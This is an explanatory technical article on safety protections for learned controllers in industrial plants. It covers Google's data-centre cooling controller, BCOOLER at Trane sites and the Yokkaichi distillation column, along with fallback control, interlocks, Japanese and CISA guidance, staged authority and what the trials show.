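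In an interview in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), Yokogawa vice president Hiroshi Tanoguchi said the company had also verified the model with reference to Japanese government guidelines on AI reliability. These guidelines were not fully independent of the project. According to Yokogawa, the committee that wrote them included Keiichiro Kobuchi, who proposed the project at Yokogawa, and Masataka Masutani, who managed production engineering at the plant's operator.

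### Which model ran after the shutdown

A plant shutdown is a good test of a learned controller because maintenance can suddenly change the equipment. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after plant modifications. This may not conflict with the new version of April 2022, because the two statements may be about different shutdowns.

Most of the evidence suggests a single shutdown. In Chemical Processing, Hasegawa writes that the 35-day run ended on 21 February 2022, when the unit stopped for annual maintenance. That is almost certainly the shutdown that preceded the April version. It is also the only one whose timing Yokogawa describes in its 2023 announcement. The announcement adds that the test resumed afterwards and was still running. In *Smart control, real impact*, Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), all staff of Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, describe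 the 35-day trial and then report that the model resumed after a routine shutdown without needing retraining.

The column may have shut down a second time. If maintenance was annual, it would have stopped again around February 2023, before the announcement, and the April 2022 version could have continued unchanged after that. ENEOS Materials' *スマート保安官民協議会 高圧ガス保安部会 進捗報告* (2024), a progress report to a council on industrial safety, lists the controller as operating continuously in February 2023. This makes a long stop that month less likely but doesn't rule out one at another time. Settling this would require maintenance dates and a record of model versions.

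If both statements concern the early 2022 shutdown, Yokogawa's claim that the old model "could remain in use" is consistent with the model having been replaced. Tanoguchi's later claim that the same model "remained in use" despite changes in the raw material contradicts a replacement, unless "model" means the general design rather than the exact version.

The companies also don't describe the plant modifications, which may have barely affected the column, or say what changed in the revised model. The engineers may have corrected the simulator and retrained the policy, which would have reduced the model error, or they may have only increased the penalty for moving away from the target level, which would have made the policy more cautious but left the simulator's errors in place.

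### Does exploration create the risk it is meant to reduce?

Exploration means trying actions whose results the model can't yet predict well, in a plant that people depend on. Lazic and colleagues' initial model of the server floor predicted that temperatures and pressures would never change, so they couldn't use it to identify unsafe actions. They relied on the bounds to keep the floor safe while they moved the fans and valves at random for hours.

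Random actions add risk compared with leaving the conventional controller in charge, but they probably reduce it compared with letting an optimizer run on a model trained only on old logs. Such an optimizer also tries unfamiliar actions, and it favors those whose danger the model underestimates. In the invented 45°F example, this made the optimizer break the limit more often than a random choice would. Random actions also give the model information that the optimizer's choices may not provide, as the comparison between Models 1 and 3 suggests.

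Restricting exploration makes it safer but less useful. Moving a valve only between 40% and 60% open gives no direct information about its effect at 20%. Three hours of exploration also cover only the weather and server load of those three hours. BCOOLER keeps exploring, so it can cover more conditions, but it spends about 70 minutes a day on actions it would not otherwise have chosen. Its safety during these steps still depends on the constraint filter.

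Neither project published a count of limit violations during exploration, so the size of the added risk is unknown. At Yokkaichi, the trial and error took place in the simulator, where mistakes can't harm the plant. But the engineers still had to run the policy on the real column to see how it behaved there, and they used data from the column's operation in the April 2022 revision.

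## Rule-based checks, fallback control and interlocks

Even a model that developers retrain every day makes some wrong predictions, and the controller can act on one before new data correct it. At Google's cooling plants, the Trane sites and Yokkaichi, engineers therefore surrounded the learned controller with conventional protections:

- A *pre-execution check* compares a proposed action with fixed rules before the equipment receives it, and rejects or changes an action that breaks one.
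- A *fallback controller* is the conventional control, automatic or manual, that takes over when the learned controller loses its authority.
- An *interlock* acts on the plant's measured state, whichever controller is in charge.

Suppose a cooling plant's supply water must not exceed 45°F, at least one pump must run, and an interlock stops any chiller whose water falls to 36°F, because ice could burst its tubes. A rule-based check would reject a command to stop every pump, but it would pass a 48°F setpoint that lies within the permitted range, even if that setpoint makes the water too warm. Engineers could add a temperature prediction to the check, but that prediction can be wrong too. When the water reaches 46°F, a fallback controller can lower the setpoint, which shortens the violation but can't prevent it. The interlock does nothing about 46°F water, which is harmless to the chiller. At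 36°F it would stop the chiller whichever controller was running, and the building would lose that chiller's cooling.

### One action through Google's eight mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms for Google's cooling-plant controller but describe most of them in a single sentence. An invented example shows how they work together. Suppose the cooling water must stay at or below 65°F, and at 14:00 the cloud program evaluates slowing the cooling-tower fans from 70% to 45%. Its neural networks wrongly predict that the water will stay at 64°F.

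The program first applies *uncertainty estimation* and keeps the action because the networks' confidence in it is high. It then carries out the first half of *two-layer verification* by checking the action against an internal list of safety constraints that the data-centre operators defined. The predicted temperature of 64°F satisfies these constraints, so the cloud sends the action to the data centre.

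The local control system then checks the command a second time, against its own constraints. If these require a fan speed of at least 30%, a command of 45% passes and the fans slow down. If a software fault had changed the command to 15%, the local system would have rejected it. Gamble and Gao add that the local check leaves operators in full control of the operating boundaries, so a change to the cloud software can't widen them.

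The third mechanism is *constant communication* between the cloud and the plant. If the connection failed just after the fans slowed, the cloud couldn't send a later action to speed them up again, so the plant would need to detect the failure and stop waiting. Gamble and Gao don't describe what happens when the connection fails, but the mechanism's most likely purpose is to detect such a failure.

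By 14:20 the water has reached 66°F. *Continuous monitoring* detects the violation, and *automatic failover* puts the system into what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state. They don't define the term, which could mean a set of cautious preset values or holding the current values until another controller takes over. Here, holding the current values would leave the fans at 45% while the water kept warming.

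The *backup rules and heuristics* are the conventional automation already on site. Suppose the fans are running at 45% and these rules call for 80%. *Smooth transfer* prevents a sudden jump, for example by raising the speed five percentage points a minute for seven minutes. The water may keep warming during that time, so engineers have to weigh the length of the violation against the shock to the equipment.

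Part of a PID loop's output depends on the accumulated gap between reading and setpoint. If an idle loop keeps accumulating that gap for hours while another controller runs the fans, it may command full speed as soon as it takes over. Engineers usually avoid this with bumpless transfer, which makes the idle loop's output follow the actual fan speed, so that it would start from 45%. Google didn't state in its announcement which method its engineers used.

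The last mechanism is *human override*, which takes precedence over any action from the learned controller. An operator who saw the water warming at 14:10 could have switched out of AI control ten minutes before the automatic failover.

The action passed both checks because it broke no rule and the prediction had low estimated uncertainty. Gamble and Gao describe failover as happening after a violation, so these mechanisms would shorten this violation but not prevent it. Engineers could prevent some violations by setting the failover threshold below the real limit, say at 63°F, but the controller would then be switched off more often on days when the water would have stayed within 65°F.

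### How much a second check adds

If two checks each miss one bad action in 100 and fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same action only once in 10,000. But if half of each check's misses come from a shared cause, such as a limit missing from both lists, that cause alone lets through one bad action in 200, and adding the second check only about halves the number of misses.

Google's two checks run in different places, which protects against a corrupted message or a fault in the cloud software. But the operators defined the constraints in the cloud and also control the local boundaries, so a limit they forgot could be missing from both. Both checks could also rely on the same thermometer. Gamble and Gao call the second check redundant but don't give enough detail to show how independent it was.

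### The switch at the Trane sites

At the Trane sites, the rule-based controller ran the plant by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the plant accepted them only after the operator of the building management system had flipped a switch. Luo and colleagues describe three ways in which BCOOLER could lose control again:

- It broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount.
- It produced no action, because of a software bug or conflicting constraints.
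- The developers or the provider of the building management system felt uncomfortable with its recommendations and disabled it.

The tolerance fits the developers' view that small violations were acceptable, but it allows them however long they last. With a 45°F limit and a hypothetical 1°F tolerance, water at 46.1°F would end BCOOLER's control, but BCOOLER could keep the water at 45.9°F all day. A second rule that multiplied the excess by its duration could catch such long, small violations.

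After a manual removal, Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume. The paper is less clear on whether this was also required after an automatic removal. Manual re-entry is useful in either case, because BCOOLER could repeat a wrong prediction until the next daily retraining. With automatic re-entry, it could have warmed the water and lost control several times in an afternoon. Manual re-entry also lets a person find out what went wrong before BCOOLER resumes. The team found some faulty sensor data by investigating after they noticed that the plant had removed BCOOLER.

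The fallback at these sites was also used regularly, because BCOOLER and the rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. Each handover took time to have its full effect, so Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after it from their analysis to avoid attributing one controller's effects to the other. A fallback that takes over during a violation may need some of that time to bring the water back within its limit.

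The building management system's own checks protect the equipment by modifying actions, but this can cause errors in the model's predictions. Suppose BCOOLER requests a setpoint of 48°F and a check lowers it to 45°F. If the log stores the request, the networks learn that requesting 48°F produces 45°F water. That prediction is correct while the check stays in place, but if an engineer later relaxes the check, the same request produces water 3°F warmer. Luo and colleagues treat such modifications as part of the plant's response to an action, which suggests that the networks learned from the requests.

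### A person as the fallback at Yokkaichi

At Yokkaichi, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active alongside the learned controller, and operators could return to conventional DCS operation. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told Control Global that the AI model was "never the only safety barrier". According to Yokogawa (2022), the team had planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned. Yokogawa built the controller, while JSR, which ran the plant, considered what safety systems were needed. This division makes it less likely that one mistaken assumption about the column shaped both the controller and the safety systems.

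Conventional automation had failed to manage these two valves, so returning to the DCS here means handing them to an operator, unlike at Google or the Trane sites. The operator has to notice the problem, take over and choose good valve positions, and may have little recent practice at this after four years of automatic operation. The public accounts don't mention automatic removal of the learned controller, as in BCOOLER, or regular manual shifts to maintain the skill.

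Yokogawa defines an interlock narrowly, as a mechanism that prevents startup unless certain conditions hold. Such a rule can't stop a running column from slowly overfilling. For that, a plant needs an alarm or an automatic shutdown. Yokogawa says that the DCS works with emergency shutdown and fire protection systems, but it doesn't say which of them, if any, would respond to the column's liquid level, or at what level.

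Sakura's principle would be satisfied even if the other barriers used the same level sensor as the controller. If that sensor stuck at the target value, the controller would not adjust the valves and the alarm would not sound.

### Japan's two kinds of protection

*Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, addresses this problem and distinguishes two protections that people often group together.

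An *external safety mechanism* is software or hardware that monitors the learned component's output and limits or overwrites it when necessary. It might block a valve position that is outside an allowed range or contradicts another system's output. Engineers must be able to assess the mechanism with established methods for safety equipment, such as those in the standard IEC 61508.

A *safety-related system independent of the machine-learning system*, such as an interlock, keeps the equipment in a safe state regardless of the learned system's inputs, calculations and outputs. The diagram in the guidelines shows separate inputs for the learned component, the external mechanism and the independent system. The external mechanism corrects a decision, whereas the independent system sounds an alarm or shuts down equipment.

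Google's two verification steps and the rule-based limits at Yokkaichi resemble external safety mechanisms, and the interlocks resemble independent systems. But under the guidelines, an external safety mechanism must run at all times, and engineers must have based its design on a formal safety assessment. The public accounts don't establish that the verification steps and rule-based limits met these requirements. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes summarized the Yokkaichi project while operators still approved each action. In that summary, the council gives only a generic example of an external mechanism, whereas it names a specific one for a pipe-corrosion project in the same document.

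The distinction affects how good the learned component has to be. Safety engineers grade the reliability of a protective function by its safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function that the plant rarely needs has an average chance of between 1% and 10% of failing when it is needed. The guidelines prohibit giving a learned component any safety function at SIL 2 or higher. Below SIL 1 they add three finer grades, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, based on possible harm and how easily people could intervene.

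A qualifying external mechanism lowers the required grade by one step. For example, if a person confirms each decision and a mistake could cause no more than a scratch or less than 10 million yen of direct damage, the grade is 0.2. The mechanism lowers it to 0.1, which can reduce the requirements for training data and testing. If an independent system rules out injury and direct damage altogether, the grade for those risks is 0.

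This gives developers a reason to add protections, but it also lets them use a less thoroughly tested model, which is reasonable only if the protections work when the model fails. Under the guidelines, engineers should therefore pay special attention to whether an external software mechanism is independent of the learned component. The guidelines also count an ensemble as a single component, on the grounds that redundancy is difficult to ensure with several learned models. BCOOLER's ten networks would therefore not count as ten separate safeguards.

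### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries issued broader, voluntary advice for operators of critical infrastructure, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, led the work with an Australian counterpart.

The advice resembles what the earlier deployments had done. Operators are advised to provide a way back to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds at which a plant stops using the AI system, as with BCOOLER's automatic removal. They are also advised to add the system's possible failures, and the steps for bypassing it, to existing safety procedures.

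On other points the guidance is more cautious than the deployments were. It recommends limiting AI control without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI does change the control logic, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors as points for a person to intervene. It also warns that people may lose the skill to run equipment manually, a particular concern at Yokkaichi.

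CISA also prefers designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving outside software lasting access to the network. This suits a program that only gives advice, but a cloud controller like Google's has to send a new action into the plant every five minutes. The local check therefore also defends against an intruder who takes over the cloud software, although the intruder could still send harmful actions that the check permits.

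NIST is developing more specific US guidance. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) outlined a NIST profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes the profile as a guide to risk-management practices for sectors such as energy, water and transport, and invites operators to help shape it. These April 2026 documents announce the work but don't yet set technical requirements for checks or interlocks.

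### Which of BCOOLER's two sensors was wrong?

BCOOLER's 47°F setpoint shows why separate inputs matter. This setpoint kept the supply-pipe sensor at its 45°F limit because the chillers' own thermometers read 2°F higher than that sensor. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement because the controller had corrected for miscalibrated sensors.

It is an improvement if the chiller thermometers were wrong. But two disagreeing sensors don't reveal which one is at fault. Suppose instead that the pipe sensor reads 2°F too low:

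| Chiller setpoint | Chiller reading | Pipe reading | Actual water if the chiller thermometers are wrong | Actual water if the pipe sensor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45°F | 45°F | 43°F | 43°F | 45°F |
| 47°F | 47°F | 45°F | 45°F | 47°F |

The log is the same in both cases. If the pipe sensor is faulty, the old 45°F setpoint was correct and BCOOLER's change makes the water 2°F too warm. The energy data don't distinguish the cases either, since raising the temperature by 2°F saves roughly 4% of chiller power in both.

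Some evidence supports the favorable interpretation. Luo and colleagues show that calibrating the chiller thermometers caused a large jump in their readings, so these thermometers did drift. Sensor location is a poor explanation for the gap, at least when a single chiller is running. The paper notes that the sensors may disagree even when both are accurate, because they sit in slightly different places. But chilled water usually gains a little heat on its way through a pipe, which would make the pipe reading higher, not 2°F lower. The paper doesn't report a comparison with a third, trusted thermometer in the 47°F case, which would have settled the matter.

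If the pipe sensor was wrong, most of the protections would have missed the error:

- The action check passes 47°F, because the permitted range runs from 40 to 52°F.
- The uncertainty filter gives no warning, because the networks predict the pipe reading accurately and agree with one another.
- Retraining leaves the error in place, because the new data come from the same sensor.
- The automatic removal doesn't act, because the pipe sensor shows no violation.
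- The rule-based controller could restore the safe setpoint, but nothing prompts the plant to switch to it.
- An interlock that protects the chiller has no reason to stop it at 47°F.

The violation could continue indefinitely unless the building management system had a stricter check or people in the building noticed the humidity. If the pipe sensor drifted slowly, daily retraining would worsen the violation, because the controller would learn to raise the setpoint a little further each time the reading fell. A controller that kept the setpoint at 45°F would be unaffected.

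Whether this counts as constraint exploitation depends on what the limit is meant to protect. The prediction matches the sensor reading, so a test on logged data would show no model error. But the prediction is 2°F below the actual water temperature, and the optimizer chose the setpoint because of that error.

A simple remedy is to apply the limit to the warmer of the two readings. This would keep the water at or below 45°F as long as one of the sensors was accurate. But if the chiller thermometers are wrong, this rule would prevent the 47°F setpoint and lose the 4% saving. A third thermometer could protect the limit without losing the saving, because it would probably agree with the accurate sensor. It has to be a separate instrument, because an alarm that receives its own copy of the pipe sensor's signal also receives that sensor's error.

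### A limit that nobody wrote down

One of the two Trane sites included shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Suppose a storage room in the clinic stays cool enough for medicines only if the supply water is at 43°F or below. The old rules always supplied water at 42 or 43°F, so the room never became too warm and nobody listed the requirement. If BCOOLER then raised the water to 45°F, it would stay within every written limit, but the room would be too warm for the medicines.

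Adding a second check doesn't help, because the limit is missing from both lists. Continuous monitoring finds no violation, and the chiller's interlocks don't trip because pressures and flows are normal. Switching to the rule-based controller would fix the problem within hours, since its rules happen to keep the plant within the missing limit. But someone first has to notice that the medicines are too warm, connect this with the chiller plant and call the operator.

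Even after the discovery, the new limit may be hard to express as a constraint. BCOOLER's configuration required every observation constraint to refer to a specific sensor that the controller's actions could affect. If the room has no thermometer connected to the system, engineers need a substitute, such as a 43°F limit on the supply water. That would protect the medicines but give up savings whenever warmer water would have kept the room cool enough.

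An alarm for unfamiliar operation could catch such a case even if the limit were not programmed into it. CISA suggests recording a known good state for the plant and, as operators gain experience, moving from fixed thresholds to detecting anomalies. A rule that flagged supply water warmer than any in the past year would alert the operator on BCOOLER's first day at 45°F. It would also flag every harmless new high that saved energy, and after a few weeks of these alerts the operator might stop investigating them.

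The delay can be much longer when the damage is gradual. Suppose a learned controller moves a valve every minute, whereas operators moved it every 15 minutes, and each movement is small and permitted. Temperatures and levels look better than before, so operators have no reason to intervene, and the first sign of trouble may be a worn valve at the next maintenance shutdown.

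## Extending the controller's authority in stages

Fallback controllers and interlocks limit the damage after a learned controller makes a mistake. Engineers can also limit how much a new controller may do at first and give it more authority as evidence accumulates. This authority has three separate measures:

- *Approval* is who decides whether an action reaches the plant, either a person each time or the controller alone.
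- *Width* is how far the bounds let the controller's actions range.
- *Duration* is how long the controller runs without a person setting or approving its actions, even if someone is watching.

Operators can extend one kind of authority while limiting another. Google let its cooling-plant controller act without approval but kept it within a narrow operating regime. BCOOLER didn't need approval for each action either, but it alternated with the conventional controller, running for about a day at a time.

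### From prediction to direct control at Google

Google started with a model that made predictions but had no control over equipment. *Better data centers through machine learning* (Kava, 2014) describes how the engineer Jim Gao trained a model to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to that of its computing equipment. When Google had to take some servers offline for a few days, its engineers used the model to choose a temporary cooling setup.

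Kava puts the model's accuracy at 99.6%, but as with BCOOLER's early networks, a low average error doesn't show that a model can choose actions. If a site's PUE always stayed between 1.10 and 1.14, guessing 1.12 every time would be at least 98% accurate.

By 2016 the program recommended actions. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*, describe one ensemble of neural networks that predicted future PUE and two more that predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour. The program used the temperature and pressure predictions to check that its recommendations would keep the plant within its limits. Evans and Gao turned the recommendations on and off at a live data centre and found that following them reduced cooling energy by up to 40%.

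Data-centre managers decided whether to apply each recommendation. The operators told Gamble and Gao that they had learned from the system, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines, but that implementing its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. The later controller made one decision every five minutes, which would have meant 288 recommendations a day at each plant.

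The workload was a good reason to want direct control, but it didn't show that approval was unnecessary. In MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), Kava gave a reason more relevant to safety, saying that managers trusted the earlier system and had few concerns about delegating more to it. Under direct control, a manager could still see the program's confidence in a proposed change and intervene.

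Google announced direct control in August 2018 but had probably started it the previous autumn, since Gamble and Gao's graph of the controller's performance begins in September 2017. Cooling efficiency was at first 12% better than in the past, and the improvement grew to about 30% over nine months. The narrower regime may partly explain why the initial improvement was so far below the 40% from 2016, but the two figures also use different measures and comparisons.

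Gamble and Gao planned to widen the bounds as the technology matured. Google appears never to have reported publicly whether it did. In written answers for Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Gao said the more immediate plan was to extend the controller to other sites. According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), the industry's best-known benchmark is still the 2016 figure, from the stage when people approved the controller's actions.

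### From simulator to routine use at Yokkaichi

The Yokkaichi project documented more of its stages:

| Date | Stage | Who set the two valves |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Yokogawa and JSR start the project | Operators |
| March 2021 | A government document describes an advisory system | Operators |
| 2021 | Operators enter the controller's recommended values by hand | Operators, guided by the controller |
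| 17 January to 21 February 2022 | The controller runs for 35 days in closed loop | Controller |
| Spring 2022 to March 2023 | Testing continues for almost a year | Controller |
| 30 March 2023 | The companies announce formal adoption | Controller |
| 2026 | The plant reports more than four years of operation | Controller |

JSR, whose rubber business was about to become ENEOS Materials, explained the early stages to a government and industry safety council in March 2022. Its engineers first checked the simulator against past plant data, a step not mentioned in the companies' other accounts. The program could then complete a month of learning in a day. The team trained it several times and kept the model that performed best when compared with past data.

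Next, the team installed the system at the plant and studied its responses to live readings and two years of past data. According to Chemical Processing, Yokogawa's general procedure also has the plant's technical staff check that the controller connects correctly to the safety and alarm systems.

Operators then moved the valves as the controller recommended. JSR told the council that this lasted three months, whereas Control Global reports six months with people in the loop. The longer figure may include the review of live data or pauses to improve the model. JSR's figure is probably more accurate for the hand-entry period, because JSR gave it for that specific step and only months afterward.

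The 35 days of closed-loop control followed. A plant staff member later told Yokogawa that several operators had called during this time to ask if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Control Global reports no manual takeover during the run, so the operators evidently left the controller on.

The test resumed after the maintenance shutdown. METI's *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第 4 回） 議事録* (2023), the same council's minutes from a year later, puts the controller's uptime at over 95% for the year, so it was off for at most about 18 days. Part of that downtime was a stop to replace the model after the plant restarted. This could reconcile Yokogawa's two accounts of the model, because the old version may have worked on the modified plant for a short time before the new one replaced it in April 2022.

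### The argument for staging

Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told Control Global that the long review period reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model. The general argument for stages is that each one adds little risk and provides the evidence for moving to the next. This holds only if a controller's behavior in one stage predicts its behavior in the next, people can recognize a bad recommendation, and each stage includes the conditions that matter.

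The hand-entry period at Yokkaichi is the best evidence for extending authority in stages. JSR reported that product quality varied too much and that the liquid level at the bottom of the column swung too widely. Earlier checks on the simulator and past data had not prevented these faults. The engineers analyzed the model's behavior and improved it before they let it control the valves directly.

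Entering the values by hand may have caused some of the swings. If a policy is designed to move the valves every minute but operators enter new values every 15 minutes, its corrections arrive late. An advisory stage can therefore make a controller look worse than it would be in direct control.

The controller tended to run somewhat high in both the hand-entry and closed-loop stages. JSR doesn't specify in its account which measurement this refers to. The team accepted the deviation because it didn't harm product quality.

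### What an advisory stage leaves out

Operators who reject bad recommendations protect the plant, but they also make the controller's results look better than its decisions. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 would break a limit. The operators reject the ones that look strange and apply the rest:

| | Safe | Would break a limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks strange, rejected | 60 | 40 | 100 |
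| Looks ordinary, applied | 890 | 10 | 900 |

Only 10 of the 900 applied actions (1.1%) break a limit. If the same controller then acts without approval, 50 in 1,000 (5%) do. To predict how it will behave in direct control, engineers have to examine the rejected recommendations too. This is difficult because those actions were never taken, so nobody observed their effects.

Rejecting a recommendation also keeps the model from learning its real effect. Suppose a network wrongly predicts that a certain combination of fan speed and pump flow is safe and inexpensive to run. If the operators reject it every time, the log never contains its effect, and retraining can't correct the prediction. When direct control begins, the optimizer still ranks that combination first and the operators no longer block it, so the advisory stage has only postponed the problem. Engineers could reduce this danger by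 turning the operators' reasons for rejection into explicit limits before removing the approval step.

Operators also interrupt sequences of bad actions during the advisory stage. If a policy's mistake raises the column's level by one percentage point at each step, an operator may overrule it after two steps, so the deviation never exceeds 2%. In closed loop, the same mistake would take the level to the edge of its 5% band in five steps.

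Even a complete set of results applies only to the model version that produced it. The new Yokkaichi model started in April 2022, less than ten weeks after the closed-loop trial ended, so it can't have had its own three-month hand-entry period in between. It did benefit from data collected while the earlier version was operating. Plant staff told Yokogawa that they could return to the current model if a later one failed, but this limits the harm from a bad update only if they notice the problem in time.

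BCOOLER changed far more often, because its developers retrained it every day. This made a separate advisory period for each version impossible, so Luo and colleagues relied on automated tests of the controller's predictions. Their paper describes no stage in which people approved each action. The schedule was also short, since the facility manager expected BCOOLER to match the conventional controller within a few weeks.

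A change in how the controller's actions are approved can also make an earlier safety assessment out of date. The published assessment by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes covers only the advisory version of the Yokkaichi program. Under Japan's guidelines, direct control may need a higher reliability grade because nobody confirms each action. The companies have not published an assessment of the closed-loop version.

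### Recognizing a bad recommendation

The facility managers at the Trane sites could easily recognize a broken constraint, but operators have a harder task in advisory mode because they must judge an action before they can see its results.

How unfamiliar a recommendation looks is a poor guide to whether it is safe. Gao told Trellis that Google's program had suggested reducing the flow of water that helps remove heat from the cooling system, when conventional logic was to increase it. The suggestion proved useful, but a cautious operator might have rejected it. In the invented example, operators who reject every unfamiliar recommendation lose 60 safe actions, some of which may save energy. Accepting them all would also let through the 40 that break a limit.

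The ten bad actions that look ordinary are a separate problem. A setpoint of 45°F looks normal to an operator who has used it for years, but it is unsafe if yesterday's recalibration changed what the thermometer reads. In that case, the recalibration has made both the operator's experience and the model's training data out of date.

Operators could judge recommendations better if each came with a prediction they could check. If the program predicts 44°F water in 15 minutes and the sensor then reads 45°F, the operator learns that the prediction was 1°F too low, even though the water is still within its limit. The Yokkaichi policy makes no such predictions, so its operators had to judge the valve positions themselves.

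People can also notice limits that nobody wrote down. A building manager who sees a recommendation for warmer water may remember that the clinic's storage room needs colder water, and the engineers can add that limit. This works only while the manager thinks about each recommendation. After thousands of harmless ones, the manager may approve them out of habit, and removing the approval step then does little except save work.

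The calls at Yokkaichi show another weakness of human supervision. Operators could stop the controller, but some phoned for permission first. When a limit is minutes away, there may not be time for a call. Operators would use the override faster if a clear rule let them stop the controller without asking and protected them from blame for an unnecessary stop.

The operators were still uneasy after months of entering the controller's values, possibly because closed-loop operation looked different. The plant's staff say the controller can operate the two valves at the same time, which a person can't do. By the time of the interview, the operators felt comfortable with the controller and the staff rated its reliability at 100%. Such confidence makes people less likely to stop a good controller, but it can also delay their response when the controller is wrong.

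### Actions admitted by wider bounds

When engineers widen the bounds, an optimizing controller tends to choose the newly allowed actions at once, though it has never tried them. Suppose a plant has capped its chiller setpoint at 45°F for a year, and engineers raise the cap to 47°F. If warmer water saves energy, the controller may go to 47°F on the first suitable day. It would then spend much of its time above 45°F, where the previous year's data provide no direct evidence.

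Widening the permitted ranges of several settings together creates many new combinations. Five settings with ten permitted values each give 100,000 combinations. Allowing one more value for each setting adds 61,051, all of which include at least one value the controller was not allowed to use before.

Smaller steps help if the model's error grows gradually. Engineers could raise the cap by half a degree, collect data, retrain the model and repeat, so that the model never has to predict more than half a degree beyond its training data. But some effects appear suddenly. If a cooling coil stops drying the air properly once the water is warmer than 46°F, a successful trial at 45.5°F gives little warning.

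Relaxing the constraints at the Trane sites, the clearest documented case of widening the controller's authority, carried less of this risk because the conventional controller had already taken the newly permitted actions. However, Luo and colleagues warn that a model that accurately predicts the effects of the old controller's actions may not do so for BCOOLER's.

When a controller is extended to another site, much of the evidence also has to be gathered again, even if the controller's bounds stay the same. Evans and Gao noted that each data centre has its own architecture and environment, so a model tuned for one may not suit another. The public evidence for BCOOLER ends with its two trials, which Rawat distinguishes from a broad and durable rollout.

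If engineers remove approval and widen the bounds at different times, they can more easily tell which change caused a later violation. They could also restore approval only for actions in the newly permitted range, so that operators would review a few unfamiliar actions a day instead of all 288.

### Conditions that a stage misses

The 35-day run at Yokkaichi took place in winter, so it tested how the controller handled sudden cooling from rain and snow but not summer heat. The following year of testing included summer, and outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. JSR also told the safety council in March 2022 that it still had to find out how much changes to the plant's equipment would affect the model.

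BCOOLER's three-month tests took place between the warm and cold seasons. Luo and colleagues say the varied weather gave them more confidence that the controller would work all year. But different actions and constraints apply when a plant switches in cold weather to cooling without compressors (*free cooling*). One of their tests ended on 1 November, so it may have included little free cooling and didn't cover midwinter.

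An upset during an advisory stage may not test the controller. If a heat source fails and the operators take over from memory, the plant recovers, but nobody learns what the controller would have done. Operators are also at their best as a fallback during this stage, because entering valve positions every day keeps them in practice.

Engineers can also extend a controller's authority by operating condition, for example by testing it in steady operation before adding a change of raw material. The oil refiner ENEOS Corporation told the safety council in 2022 that the program for its own butadiene unit was for steady operation, not start-ups or shutdowns. It was also developing a way to show when the program had too little data for a reliable prediction. A year later, according to METI, its program for crude-oil distillation could almost keep the unit stable in steady operation, and the company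 planned to try switches between crude oils from April 2023.

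## What the trial results show about limits kept and broken

A trial can support three separate claims: that the controller saved energy, that it kept the plant within its limits, and that a particular safeguard was the reason it did. Energy meters and a fair baseline are enough to show a saving. To show that the controller kept the plant within its limits, its developers have to count violations under the new controller and the old one, and record how large each violation was and how long it lasted. To credit a safeguard, they have to run the same controller without it. Nobody has published such a test for any of the four deployments.

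Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *From Data to Valves* for a controller of cooling valves in hotels. Simulator tests support claims only about the simulator. Comparing the controller's choices with logged data shows how those choices relate to the data, but measuring the effects on comfort and energy use requires a pilot in which the controller moves the valves. Their controller was still in shadow mode on 104 units, calculating valve positions that the building didn't use, so they claim no savings.

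These are the main results of the four deployments:

| Case | Reported saving | Baseline | Published evidence on limits | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trane sites | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy | Trane's rule-based controller, on alternate days | Violation rates for one site, comparable to the baseline's | Staff of DeepMind, Google and Trane |
| Google server floor | 6% or 9.3% of dollar cost, depending on the version | Conventional PID controllers | How closely readings followed their targets | Google staff |
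| Google cooling plant | 12% at launch, later about 30%, in energy per ton of cooling | The plants' past performance | A general statement that operation was safe | Google and DeepMind staff |
| Yokkaichi column | 40% of steam | Earlier manual control | No off-spec product or manual takeover in 35 days | Yokogawa, JSR and ENEOS Materials |

All of these figures come from organizations that built, sold or used the controller. Each reported a saving, but only the Trane trials have a published comparison of violation rates.

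### The Trane trials

In each of the two three-month tests, BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, so each controller covered every day of the week once a fortnight. Luo and colleagues dropped the two hours after each handover, grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers within each group. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to groups in which the plant spent more time.

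Comparing the controllers within groups of hours with similar weather keeps milder weather from being counted as a saving. Suppose BCOOLER uses 180 kW in mild hours and 380 kW in hot ones, while the old controller uses 200 and 400. If 60% of BCOOLER's hours are mild but only 40% of the old controller's are, their overall averages are 260 and 320 kW, a difference of 19%. Within the groups, the savings are 10% in mild hours and 5% in hot ones, which average 7.5%.

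BCOOLER saved 9% on the university campus and 13% in the mixed-use building. Engineers had tuned Trane's controller while preparing the sites, so a typical plant might have saved more. The savings were largest in cool weather and at low loads. Luo and colleagues suggest that a controller has less room to improve when the plant is running near full capacity.

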